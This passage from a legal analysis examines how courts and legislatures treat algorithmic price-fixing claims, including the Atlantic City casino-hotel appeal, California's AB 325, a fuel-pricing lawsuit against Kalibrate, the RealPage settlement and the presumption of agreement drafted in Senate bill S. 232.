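The guests relied on figures from New Jersey's gambling regulators to show that the casino-hotels had broken with their past pricing. The hotels had traditionally offered cheap rooms to attract gamblers. Between 2017 and 2019, their combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent while room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, did not follow the pattern. Its arrival may explain some of the empty rooms elsewhere, but a new competitor would normally push prices down.

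The trial judge dismissed the complaint in 2024, finding it very similar to the one in Nevada. She thought the hotels had not acted in parallel because they had signed up at different times over 14 years, and that the guests had not adequately alleged any pooling of confidential data. The hotels also kept the final say over their prices. In her view, the alleged conspiracy lacked an agreement connecting the hotels to one another.

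On appeal, the guests argued that the judge should not have relied on the Las Vegas case, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*. Two months later, Law360 reported the casinos' argument that nothing prevents businesses from separately choosing the same service. Berger Montague (2025) reported that one of its lawyers, representing the American Antitrust Institute in support of the guests, told the court that the dismissal showed firms a simple way to fix prices with algorithms.

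On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reinstated the complaint. It held that the relevant parallel conduct was the hotels' continuing use of the software and the movement of their prices and occupancy after 2017. The hotels' sign-up dates mattered little, because the guests did not claim that the conspiracy began then. The judges added that software can learn and change, so an arrangement may become collusive years after the first firm joins.

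The court then turned to the plus factors. Years of financial difficulty had given the hotels a motive, but the judges acknowledged that motive often proves little in a concentrated market. They put more weight on the fact that the hotels kept rates high while occupancy fell. An ordinary hotel may earn more by charging higher rates to fewer guests, but a casino-hotel also loses what the missing guests would have spent on gambling. The court therefore thought high rates made sense only if each hotel could trust the others not to undercut it. Cendyn's former head of data science had also urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

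The alleged data-sharing and mutual knowledge linked the hotels to one another, forming the rim of the alleged conspiracy. If every hotel knew that the recommendations drew on all their private data, and that the others followed them too, a court could infer a common plan. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the algorithm combined the data. The Third Circuit considered this unreasonable, because the guests could not explain Cendyn's proprietary software before discovery. It also held that firms can fix prices without always charging the fixed price, so the hotels' occasional overrides of the recommendations did not defeat the claim.

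The main strength of this reasoning is that it does not punish claimants for failing to describe software they cannot inspect. The court was least convincing when it said it could "think of no other explanation" for the hotels' pricing, since a hotel might have learned from the software that it had been charging too little. In *Gibson*, Bea considered a similar change of strategy and saw nothing anticompetitive in a firm trying to increase its profits. The Atlantic City guests did not have to rule out that explanation, so the court could have reached the same result without dismissing it.

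The 90 per cent figure is also weaker evidence of an agreement than it appears. Both groups of guests relied on Cendyn's general claims about its clients. If hotels with no competitor on the platform accept its recommendations equally often, the figure shows that clients trust the product, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it does little to distinguish an agreement from independent use. Figures for each hotel before and after its rivals joined would be much more informative.

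The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the casinos, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same formulas in a spreadsheet. The court replied that the guests had alleged much more than the use of identical tools. It quoted another part of Ohlhausen's "guy named Bob" speech, in which Bob collects confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tells them all what to charge. If Bob may not do that, an algorithm probably may not either. The court did not decide how Cendyn's software works, and it noted that the guests would face a higher burden at the next stage.

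### A split, or two different questions?

Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, describes the two rulings as a split over nearly identical cases. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) also treats the second ruling as a break with the first, and notes that no federal appeals court had previously let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, suggest that the conflict could lead to Supreme Court review. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026, but no other appeals court had issued a conflicting ruling by then.

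On another reading, the courts answered different questions. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* calls the Atlantic City ruling the first appeals decision to directly address what a complaint about a hub-and-spoke pricing algorithm must contain, which implies that *Gibson* did not.

The second view describes the courts' decisions more accurately. The Ninth Circuit never ruled on whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with each other, and it expressly set aside situations where a vendor shares confidential data. The clearer conflict is between the Third Circuit and the Nevada trial court, which did reject a hub-and-spoke claim. But the two appeals courts also interpreted similar facts very differently. One attributed a high acceptance rate to trust in the software, while the other thought it supported an inference of agreement, so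 a future judge could cite either opinion on that point.

Cendyn's software may work in much the same way in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, but only the Atlantic City guests alleged that it used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The court had to assume that this allegation was true. If discovery shows that the software never combined the hotels' data, the Atlantic City case will lose most of its support for an agreement among the hotels.

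Trial courts have made a similar distinction. In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let tenants proceed with claims that landlords had given RealPage confidential rental data, knowing it would use the data to advise their competitors. A year later, a federal judge in Washington State allowed similar claims about software from Yardi. But several other trial courts have dismissed complaints about pricing software, according to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026).

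Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim of agreement between competitors can survive if they allegedly gave the vendor sensitive private data that it pooled to make recommendations, and fails otherwise. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* draws a more specific point from *Dai*, a case in the Northern District of California: what data a firm sends to the vendor matters, and so does whether the vendor uses that data in its final recommendations.

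### A checklist for complaints about shared software

Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) identifies three central issues: whether competitors agreed with each other to use the software, how heavily they rely on it, and how much nonpublic information they share through it. The hotel cases suggest a more detailed list.

| Allegation | Why it helps | Likely reply |
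|---|---|---|
| Rivals send current, nonpublic data to one vendor, which uses it to advise all of them | It shows a flow of information between competitors | The software uses only the client's own data and public prices |
| Each firm knows that its rivals do the same | It connects the separate contracts into a rim | Each firm chose the product on its merits |
| Firms usually follow the advice, and the vendor discourages overrides | It suggests commitment to a common price | Firms follow good advice |
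| Prices and sales changed together, contrary to past practice | It shows parallel conduct and gives it a starting date | Costs, demand or business strategy changed |
| Each firm would have gained by undercutting unless it could rely on its rivals | It makes independent action less likely | In a small market, every firm expects rivals to match a price cut |
| The vendor or the firms talked about avoiding price wars | It suggests what they wanted the software to do | The remark was ordinary sales talk |

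The first two allegations matter most. The others make an agreement more believable, but they could often be true of sellers who acted independently. Claimants cannot simply assert that a vendor pools private data, because federal rules require their lawyers to have evidence for a factual allegation or good reason to expect it from discovery. Vendors sometimes provide that evidence by advertising how much they know about a market.

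### Two agents that share nothing

The bookseller's customers would have far less to put in a complaint. Suppose the two sellers use separate AI agents from different vendors, and the agents see only public prices. The customers can allege that prices rose together while wholesale costs stayed flat, that both sellers benefited, and that either could have won customers by charging less. These facts establish parallel conduct, but they are as consistent with tacit collusion as with an agreement.

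The Third Circuit decision would not help them much. Its reasoning depends on private data passing through a hub and on each hotel's confidence in what the others would do. The booksellers have no hub, and neither manager in Harrington's example knew about the other's program. In the Ninth Circuit decision, Bea considered it lawful for firms to act alike, even after observing their competitors. A federal judge applying either decision would probably dismiss the complaint.

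Evidence from the pricing experiments could even hurt the customers. An expert could use it to show that AI agents often keep prices high, which makes the customers' losses more believable. But the agents in those experiments raised prices without any agreement between their owners, so the sellers could use the same studies to offer the judge an innocent explanation.

Running both agents on the same general-purpose language model would make little difference to the complaint. Sharing a model is more like using the same spreadsheet or research firm than joining a data pool. The complaint would be stronger if the model's supplier used one seller's confidential prices to advise the other.

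The customers would have a much better chance if they found a sign of contact between the sellers. A former employee might describe a meeting, or one agent might have sent the other a proposed price, as in the simulated auction. A public announcement inviting rivals to follow a price increase could also help. Without such evidence, the complaint against the Northtown managers, who made a deal and deleted their messages, would look the same as the complaint against the innocent Southtown managers. A federal judge would probably dismiss both before anyone had to hand over a log, although California has lowered the pleading requirement for claims under its own antitrust law.

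## Lowering the pleading requirement by statute in California

California's legislature passed AB 325 in 2025 partly so that fewer price-fixing complaints would be dismissed before anyone saw the defendants' records. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust statute since 1907, which, like section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. AB 325 contains one rule about what a complaint must allege and two prohibitions on the misuse of shared pricing software.

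### The pleading rule

Under section 16756.1, a complaint is sufficient if its factual allegations make an agreement plausible. It does not have to include "facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026). That phrase closely follows the test that *Matsushita* set for summary judgment and that some federal judges have since applied to complaints.

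The rule applies to any complaint alleging a violation of the Cartwright Act, whether or not an algorithm was involved. A complaint that builders rigged bids in person must meet the same standard as a complaint that hotels shared software. The bookseller's customers could also rely on the rule, even though the two sellers use separate agents and have no vendor in common.

### Shared algorithms and coercion

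The first prohibition covers using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. This adds little, since the state Attorney General's office, which supported the bill, acknowledged that such price-fixing was already illegal.

The definition of a common pricing algorithm changed as the bill progressed. A June 2025 version covered programs that processed "the same or substantially similar data" for a similar purpose. Business groups objected that nearly every pricing program learns from past prices, supply and demand, so independently designed programs would count as common. The September text, summarized in the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), covers any method or technology that at least two persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other commercial terms. That definition does not cover a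 tool that one firm develops for its own use.

The competitor data can be public. Two booksellers who each enter the other's advertised prices into the same general-purpose language model might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm. Doing so would be lawful unless they had an agreement or one of them coerced somebody.

The second prohibition, on coercion, requires no agreement. A person who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm may not coerce another into adopting its recommended price or commercial term. The statute does not define coercion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) describes it as imposing negative consequences on someone who rejects the recommendation, for example by charging a penalty or hiding their listings. A marketplace that hid a bookseller's offers whenever she set her own price would fit this description. Cendyn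 allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode its rates, which is a harder case because a bad score may have no consequences.

AB 325 makes coercion a violation in itself. Business groups complained that coercion "is not an antitrust concept", but the committee's analysis cites a 1982 California decision, *Kolling v. Dow Jones*, in which a supplier's coercion could establish an unlawful combination with its distributors. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) concludes that the law is less likely to affect firms that merely use a pricing algorithm, since without an agreement someone has to prove coercion.

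### What lawmakers thought they were correcting

The California Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to stop state judges from adopting the federal requirement to plead plus factors. California courts often look to Sherman Act cases when they interpret the Cartwright Act, but they have traditionally read complaints more generously than federal courts do. An older section of the Act already lets a complaint describe a conspiracy's purpose or effects without saying how, when or where it began.

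The California Assembly's analysis goes further and describes *Twombly* as requiring plaintiffs to allege facts that rule out independent conduct. This overstates the decision, which requires enough facts to make an agreement plausible. But it fairly describes how some courts have applied *Twombly*, including the Ninth Circuit in *Century Aluminum*. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in California.

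The Senate committee also pointed to the early dismissal of algorithmic pricing cases, citing the trial court rulings in the Las Vegas and Atlantic City hotel cases. The Third Circuit has since reinstated the Atlantic City complaint under the ordinary federal standard, so that dismissal is now better evidence of one judge's mistake than of a defect in federal law.

### Is "plausible" any different from the federal test?

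Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) predicts that claimants will argue that the pleading standard is now lower and defendants will argue that little has changed.

The defendants can point out that the federal test is also called plausibility. The Second and Third Circuits have held that a complaint need not rule out independent action, so section 16756.1 would mostly restate the law there. The section also doesn't mention plus factors, which appear only in the committee's analysis, so a judge who reads the text alone could still decide that parallel prices are not enough to make an agreement plausible.

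Section 16756.1 helps claimants where judges follow *Century Aluminum*. Under that decision, a judge who thinks the alleged facts fit an agreement and tacit collusion equally well could dismiss the complaint because nothing in it tends to exclude tacit collusion. The statute removes this ground for dismissal, so she must decide only whether an agreement is plausible. *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) likewise describes the change as removing a requirement.

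The difference is therefore narrow, and it may not be enough for the bookseller's customers, who have a chart of rising prices but no sign of contact between the sellers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee did not want judges to insist on plus factors, but it also expected them to keep rejecting frivolous suits against defendants who show no signs of a conspiracy. It did not explain what such a sign would be if it is not a plus factor, so reasonable judges could disagree about whether the customers' complaint meets the new rule.

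### A state rule in a federal court

Many Cartwright Act claims end up in federal court, which can hear a large class action under state law when the claimants and defendants come from different states. The judge applies the state's substantive law, such as its definition of price-fixing, but generally follows federal procedure. *Twombly* interprets Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs what a complaint must contain. In January 2026, Morgan Lewis asked whether California's lower pleading requirement would apply in federal court.

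Defendants can argue that the contents of a complaint are a matter of procedure, so federal Rule 8 controls. The California section applies "notwithstanding any other law", but a state legislature cannot override a valid federal rule. Claimants can reply that section 16756.1 belongs to a particular state offence and sets how much uncertainty California will accept before a victim can investigate. The defendants seem to have the better argument, because the section regulates only the complaint and does not change what a claimant must prove at trial.

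If federal judges in California continue to follow *Century Aluminum*, the statute will have the least effect where claimants need it most. State judges, who were already more lenient, would apply the new rule. Claimants can file in state court, but out-of-state companies can usually move a large class action to federal court. The new rule is most certain to apply in local disputes, such as one where the booksellers and all their customers are Californian.

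### The lawsuit over petrol prices

On 22 June 2026, three California drivers sued Kalibrate, which sells fuel-pricing software, and several retailers, including Marathon, BP, Circle K, Walmart and Albertsons. They filed in federal court but made no federal antitrust claim, so the judge may have to decide which pleading standard applies. ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the retailers operate more than 1,700 stations in the state. The drivers want to represent everyone who, since June 2022, has bought petrol at one of these companies' stations while it used the software.

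Their complaint, *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, by Economides and other lawyers, alleges that each retailer made an unlawful agreement with Kalibrate and that the retailers also had an agreement among themselves. Retailers allegedly give Kalibrate their past and forecast costs, sales volumes and margins. Kalibrate's software combines these with data about nearby competitors and sends new prices directly to pumps and signs.

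The sales volumes matter because, unlike prices, they are not posted on signs. A station that raises its price needs to know how many customers it will lose to rivals, and it can estimate this much better if it knows how much those rivals sell. The drivers allege that pooled volumes give each station the confidence to raise prices along with the others.

Kalibrate has said that each customer's prices are "exclusively based on data entered by that individual customer". The drivers point to advertising in which Kalibrate promises "complete visibility" of competitors, and to product demonstrations that allegedly revealed other stations' confidential sales volumes. The advertising is weak evidence, since the phrase could refer to public prices. The demonstrations are much stronger evidence if they happened as described, and under either standard the judge must assume at this stage that they did.

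The complaint also describes a menu in the software for market-wide price changes, with options to "initiate change" and "follow restoration". A restoration is a large price increase by nearly all the stations in an area at about the same time. A station may lawfully follow a competitor's posted price, so the second option could have an innocent use. It looks more suspicious if one vendor's software sets prices for both the station that leads and the one that follows.

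The estimated overcharge is less well supported. The drivers put it at about 6 cents a gallon on average and up to 30 cents where many stations use such software. They derive these figures from the study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by 38 per cent when both stations in a two-station market adopted algorithmic pricing. The drivers' direct evidence from California includes an increase of 3 to 4 cents at one Albertsons station after it adopted the software.

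The following table compares California's rule with the strict federal reading in *Century Aluminum*.

| Allegation | Strict federal reading | Section 16756.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalibrate uses rivals' private data to set each station's prices, and the retailers know it | Strong, because a station acting alone has little reason to give its sales data to its rivals' pricing adviser | Probably enough to make an agreement plausible |
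| The software has an option to start or follow a market-wide increase | Weak alone, because following a public price is lawful | Supports an agreement even though an innocent use remains possible |
| Kalibrate warns customers about a "race to the bottom" | Weak, because it may be ordinary sales talk | Helps to show what customers expected from the software |
| Margins rise most when local rivals also use pricing software | Adds little, because tacit collusion would have the same effect | Can count towards plausibility |

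If the judge finds the allegation about private data detailed enough, the complaint could survive under either standard. If she finds it too vague, the drivers will have to rely on their remaining allegations, and the choice of standard could decide the case.

The retailers also have an argument that would help them under both, which is that they control only about 26 to 41 per cent of stations in the local markets listed in the complaint. In Victorville, for example, they control 17 of 52. A cartel covering a third of the stations should lose customers to the other two-thirds. The drivers say that Kalibrate keeps most of its customer list secret, so more of those stations may be using the software, and they have included ten unnamed companies as defendants for this reason. No one can check either side's point without Kalibrate's records.

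By early December 2026, the court had issued no reported ruling on the complaint. Walmart said it would respond in court and BP declined to comment, according to Transport Topics' *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices*. *Wawa among gas station chains accused of using AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports a new lawsuit with similar claims over AI fuel-pricing software used by several companies, including Wawa.

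### The cost of letting weak cases through

Even if the drivers' complaint survives, they will still have to prove an agreement at trial. AB 325 leaves the burden of persuasion with them and creates no presumption in their favour. They also cannot avoid the requirement by using AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The Southtown managers, who bought their programs independently, should therefore win at trial under the Cartwright Act, as they would under federal law.

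Independent sellers may still have to pay for years of litigation before a case is decided. If judges let every complaint about parallel high prices proceed, four out of five cases in the invented example of 1,000 markets would be against independent sellers. Those sellers would not lose merely because they could not explain their software, as they might under a presumption, but some would settle.

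Lawsuits also cost the public about $10,500 in court staff for each eight-hour day, or $105,000 for a ten-day case, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Business groups warned that the bill's broad terms would discourage the use of pricing software, especially among small firms that rely on it to compete with larger ones. This concern applies more to the ban on coercion, a term the statute doesn't define, than to the pleading rule, but either kind of lawsuit would be expensive for a small firm.

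A stricter pleading rule, however, rejects some valid claims because the defendant holds the evidence. Kalibrate can find out which data its software uses, but the drivers cannot, however carefully they investigate. A judge could limit the expense of discovery by ordering Kalibrate to produce those records first and postponing the search through every retailer's emails. If the records showed that the software never used one station's private data to price another's petrol, the drivers would lose their best allegation before the parties had spent much.

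This makes a lower requirement easier to justify for shared vendors than for separate agents. Claimants can probably use a vendor's records to answer a specific factual question. The bookseller's customers, by contrast, would have to search two firms' correspondence for an agreement that may never have existed. If they found nothing, they still would not know whether the managers were innocent or had deleted their messages. AB 325 does not require anyone to keep pricing logs, so claimants who get past dismissal may find that the records they needed are gone.

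## Drafting a rebuttable presumption of agreement

Unlike California's change to what customers must allege, a presumption of agreement would change what they must prove. The *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (S. 232), a U.S. Senate bill, contains a detailed draft of one. Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight colleagues introduced the bill in January 2025, and it remains in the Judiciary Committee. Anyone drafting a similar rule must decide what triggers the presumption, what the court then presumes, who may rebut it, what they must show and how convincing their evidence must be.

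### The trigger

The presumption in section 5 of the bill depends on a ban in section 4. It would be unlawful to use or distribute a pricing algorithm that draws on nonpublic competitor data, or whose developer trained it on such data. The government could seek penalties of $10,000 or more for each day of a violation. Section 5 would then help claimants who sue under section 1 of the Sherman Act. To trigger the presumption against a seller, they would have to prove that:

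1. the algorithm used nonpublic competitor data, or its developer trained it on such data;
2. the seller used it to set or recommend a price or another commercial term, such as a discount;
3. another person used the same algorithm in the same market or a related one.

The presumption would apply to a vendor that distributed the algorithm to at least two persons, if the vendor intended them to use it in the same or a related market or if at least two persons actually used it that way.

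Under the bill, claimants would need to prove only the data-sharing and the common software. They would not have to prove that prices rose, that the sellers followed the recommendations or that any seller knew what its rivals were using. The Atlantic City guests, by contrast, had to allege that each hotel knew about the others, because that knowledge connected the hotels' separate contracts. The bill would not help the Las Vegas guests, because they did not allege that the software shared confidential data.

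The bookseller's customers would gain nothing either, because the bill does not cover agents that use only public prices. The presumption also requires a shared algorithm. If each bookseller obtained the other's confidential prices and gave them to its own separate program, section 4 would prohibit both programs, but the presumption of agreement in section 5 would not apply.

This narrow scope is consistent with Dorner's 2021 view that arrangements with a shared pricing vendor might already justify legislation, though it was probably too early to legislate for self-learning programs. It also avoids presuming an agreement from high prices alone, which would apply to many independent sellers.

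In another respect, the trigger is too broad. The bill defines a pricing algorithm as any computational process that uses data to set or recommend a price, and it sets no minimum for how much private data the algorithm must contain or how much that data must affect the price. Suppose many booksellers ask the same general-purpose language model for pricing advice, and its training data includes one bookseller's leaked price list. A court could find that every competitor using the model had triggered the presumption, even though the list never influenced a price. Requiring proof that the data materially affected the recommendations would exclude this case.

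Customers would still need evidence of what happens inside a vendor's system. Federal enforcers could demand a report on the algorithm, but private claimants would normally have to reach discovery to get that evidence. Their complaint would be easier to write, though, because they could describe a flow of data instead of a secret understanding.

### Where to draw the line on data

Under S. 232, data is nonpublic if the public cannot easily obtain it, regardless of its age or whether the firms' names have been removed. The definition excludes only information that does not reveal a competitor's underlying data, such as a narrative industry report.

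The U.S. Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, the rent-setting software company, distinguishes between training a model and running it to recommend a rent (*Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, and RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV.

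| Use of another landlord's data | RealPage settlement | S. 232 |
|---|---|---|
| Current private rents, to recommend a rent | Prohibited | Counts towards the trigger |
| Private lease data at least 12 months old and not from active leases, to train a model | Allowed, if the model cannot identify geographic effects below state level | Counts towards the trigger |
| Private data from a different metropolitan area, to fill gaps for a building with less than two years of its own data | Allowed, if the owner has no comparable building | Counts if that landlord competes in the same or a related market |
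| Publicly advertised rents | Allowed | Does not count |

A landlord could therefore use RealPage's software as the settlement permits and still face a presumption of conspiracy under S. 232. The landlord would also struggle to plead ignorance, because the settlement is public. Glad, who leads the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, has cited the settlement as an example of where the line falls between lawful and unlawful uses, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ's Antitrust Division Has Its Eye On 'Algorithmic Collusion'* (2026). If Congress wants a stricter line, it should say so openly and give firms time to change their software.

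The 12-month limit would not work well in a general statute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7 per cent of leases are longer. It also cautions that suitable limits depend on the industry and the facts. A petrol station's sales figures may lose most of their value to a rival within weeks, while a five-year supply contract still reveals a current price after four years. A statute could state the principle that data must no longer reveal current or future prices, and let a regulator set the age limit for each industry.

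The word "public" needs a definition too. Under the RealPage terms, it covers the asking rent that a landlord would quote to anyone who reasonably appears to be looking for a flat, but not the discount in a signed lease unless that is also readily accessible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the same case, adds that information does not become nonpublic just because a third party sells it by subscription. S. 232 leaves open whether information sold this way is public, although sellers often buy market data.

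The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that advocates stronger competition enforcement, found an ambiguity in the RealPage settlement terms. The terms restrict the use of data from properties that have a different owner from a "Subject Property". That phrase could mean the one building whose rent the software is calculating, or every building whose owner uses the software. On the second reading, RealPage could keep pooling its customers' current data. The Justice Department's explanation supports the first reading, and the institute acknowledges that other parts of the settlement do too. A statute can avoid the ambiguity by defining competitors in relation to the firm that receives the recommendation.

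The institute's larger objection is that private data is only part of the problem. Suppose RealPage recommends a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city. A landlord who expects its rivals to have received similar advice could safely raise its rents by 10 per cent without any exchange of private data. The settlement restricts some forms of common pricing. It bars RealPage from using the same artificial demand curve for different owners in one metropolitan area, even if the curve contains no private data, and from discouraging landlords who reject a recommendation. But these terms do not clearly rule out the institute's example, and S. 232 would not cover it either.

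A second trigger could cover vendors that design their recommendations to raise their clients' combined profits. This would address the harm more directly, but customers would find it harder to prove a vendor's design than a transfer of data.

### The presumed fact

Once claimants prove the trigger, S. 232 would have the court presume both that the defendant joined an agreement or conspiracy and that it restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit treated these as separate questions in the Las Vegas case, accepting that each hotel's software licence was an agreement but holding that it did not restrain trade.

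The presumption does not specify who made the agreement. An agreement between competing sellers to fix prices would be illegal *per se*, but a judge might apply the rule of reason to one between a seller and its vendor, which would make the presumption much less useful. The statute should therefore name the parties and describe what they are presumed to have agreed to do.

The closer the presumed fact is to the fact that triggers the presumption, the fewer innocent firms the rule will catch. If two hotels knowingly send private data to a vendor that uses it to advise both, it is a small inference that they agreed to exchange information and a larger one that they agreed on prices. A cautious legislature could presume only the exchange of information and leave claimants to prove that it harmed competition. This would make claimants' cases harder to prove, but courts would not have to treat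 every user of a shared tool as a cartel member.

Because of the *Gypsum* ruling on criminal intent, the presumption should also be limited to civil cases. S. 232 uses the phrase "the plaintiff establishes", which suggests a civil suit, but it expressly mentions civil cases only in a later subsection on shared liability. Adding "in a civil action" to the presumption would remove the doubt.

### Who may rebut, and with what evidence

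The only rebuttal stated in S. 232 is for defendants who neither developed nor distributed the algorithm. They must show by clear and convincing evidence that they "did not have actual knowledge or could not have reasonably known" that the algorithm used nonpublic competitor data.

The word "or" is probably a mistake. Read literally, it lets a seller rebut the presumption by proving that it did not know, even if it ignored obvious warnings. The next subsection makes distributors jointly liable if they knew or could reasonably have known about the data, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover carelessness. "Neither knew nor could reasonably have known" would be clearer. The trigger covers training data, but the rebuttal mentions only data the algorithm "used", so a seller that knew about the training could still try to claim ignorance.

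The word "developed" is also hard to apply to AI agents. A bookseller who writes instructions for a general-purpose model and connects it to her sales records has arguably developed a pricing algorithm. If a court agreed, she would lose the only stated rebuttal, while a competitor who bought a finished product would keep it.

The bill's most serious omission is that it does not let a defendant rebut the presumption by proving that it set its prices independently. A hotel might subscribe to a shared system, know that it pools private data, reject every recommendation and set its rates from its own costs. The presumption would still apply, because the hotel used the algorithm to "recommend" a price. The hotel's conduct is strong evidence that it did not agree to follow the system, but it has no bearing on what the hotel knew. The bill also states no rebuttal for vendors.

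A court might allow a defence of independent pricing under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, which applies unless another federal rule or statute provides otherwise. The hotel could argue that the bill displaces Rule 301 only where a defendant pleads ignorance, so it may still rebut the presumption with evidence that it set its prices independently. Claimants would reply that Congress listed one defence, limited it to certain defendants and attached a demanding standard of proof, and that an easier, unwritten defence would make those limits largely pointless. Both readings are reasonable, so Congress should state whether independent pricing is a defence.

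### What *Eturas* allows a firm to show

The European Union's highest court gave firms more ways to defend themselves in *Eturas*, a 2016 case about Lithuanian travel agencies that sold holidays through a shared booking system called E-TURAS. In August 2009, the system's administrator sent agencies a message through its internal mail, announcing that discounts above 3 per cent would automatically be cut to 3 per cent from that afternoon. Agencies could still offer larger discounts but had to take extra technical steps. The Lithuanian Competition Council decided that agencies which kept using the system without objecting had tacitly agreed to the cap. By the Council's account, the fines came to about €1.5 million. Some agencies said they had never received or read the message.

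The judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, separates what an agency knew from whether it took part. Because of the presumption of innocence, a court may not conclude that an agency ought to have known about the message merely because the administrator sent it. If other objective and consistent evidence supports that conclusion, the court may presume that the agency knew, as long as the agency can rebut the presumption. The court may not demand "excessive or unrealistic steps" for the rebuttal. An agency could show, for example, that it never received the message or did not open that part of the system.

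An agency that did know about the message may then be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. It can rebut this by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the plan, reported it to the authorities or regularly gave discounts above the cap. An agency could not know who else had received the message, so a clear objection to the administrator might be enough. The technical cap alone could not prove that an agency unaware of the message had agreed to anything.

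These distinctions affected the outcome when the Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania examined the evidence about each agency in May 2016 (*SACL has rendered a decision in the travel agencies' case*, 2016). The court upheld the findings against agencies that knew about the cap and did not oppose it. It cancelled the fines of agencies that had opposed the cap and of those whose knowledge the authority had failed to prove.

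In *Eturas*, the authority had to establish that an agency knew about the plan before the agency had to explain itself, whereas S. 232 would require the seller to prove that it did not know. The European approach also gives a seller practical steps to take when it discovers a problem, such as writing to the vendor to object or overriding its recommendations. An objection is easy to fake, though, so a court should give it more weight if the seller's prices also moved away from the recommended ones.

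*Eturas* is less helpful for agents that never receive such a message. Mehta (2026) observes in *Algorithmic Pricing and Tacit Collusion in Digital Markets* that the case still depended on human awareness, which may be missing when programs respond only to each other's prices. A seller's AI agent might also read the vendor's notice and adjust prices without any employee seeing the notice. The judgment does not settle whether that seller would count as aware. A statute for AI agents should settle this, and it could treat a notice as received if the firm had authorized its agent to handle that kind of message.

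### Another explanation for parallel prices

EU law also lets firms answer circumstantial evidence with a different explanation. Under an EU regulation, the authority or party that alleges an infringement must prove it. In *Eturas*, the court repeated that coincidences and other signs may together prove a concerted practice "in the absence of another plausible explanation".

Suppose an authority accuses the two booksellers because their prices rose together. The booksellers might point to a rise in wholesale costs, or to experiments in which separate pricing programs kept prices high without any agreement. If the explanation is plausible on the facts, the authority needs further evidence, such as a sign of contact. The booksellers do not have to prove that their explanation is true, so the rule resembles a burden of production.

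This protects the Southtown managers, who cannot prove that they never spoke. It also protects the Northtown managers, who can cite the same experiments to hide their deal. The explanation would separate the two pairs better if it had to be about the firms' own software. A court could ask whether those agents reach similar prices when a tester runs them separately with the same data and instructions. Even then, the Northtown managers would benefit if their programs could have reached the agreed price without the deal.

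### How strong the presumption should be

Rule 301 moves only the burden of production, so once a seller has offered enough evidence, the customers must still prove the agreement. A stronger presumption also moves the burden of persuasion to the seller, and the legislature can set the standard of proof the seller must meet.

The following table assumes that the seller has offered enough evidence to satisfy Rule 301. It treats "clear and convincing" as odds of at least 2 to 1, the approximation that Chassang and Ortner use.

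| Probability of an agreement, in the judge's view | Rule 301 | Seller must persuade by a preponderance | Seller must persuade by clear and convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Customers win | Customers win | Customers win |
| 50% | Seller wins | Customers win | Customers win |
| 40% | Seller wins | Seller wins | Customers win |
| 25% | Seller wins | Seller wins | Seller wins |

Under the preponderance standard, moving the burden of persuasion changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. This matters more when the only evidence concerns software that nobody can explain, because a judge is then more likely to end up undecided. Requiring sellers to rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence has a much larger effect, because they then lose whenever the judge puts the probability of an agreement above one-third.

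Rule 301 has the opposite weakness. A manager may be able to satisfy it by testifying that she chose her prices alone. Customers could then question her under oath and compare her account with the vendor's records, but if those records don't exist, the presumption may have achieved little beyond making her deny the agreement. A statute could leave the burden of persuasion with the customers but require more than a denial from the manager, such as records of the data her agent received and the recommendations she rejected.

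S. 232 applies its clear and convincing standard to what the seller knew, not directly to whether it made an agreement. If a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a small hotel neither knew nor could have known about the private data, the hotel has not met that standard. The court must then presume that the hotel joined a conspiracy, even though it probably did not know about the data that made the software suspicious. A preponderance standard would avoid that result.

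### Proposals to reverse the burden completely

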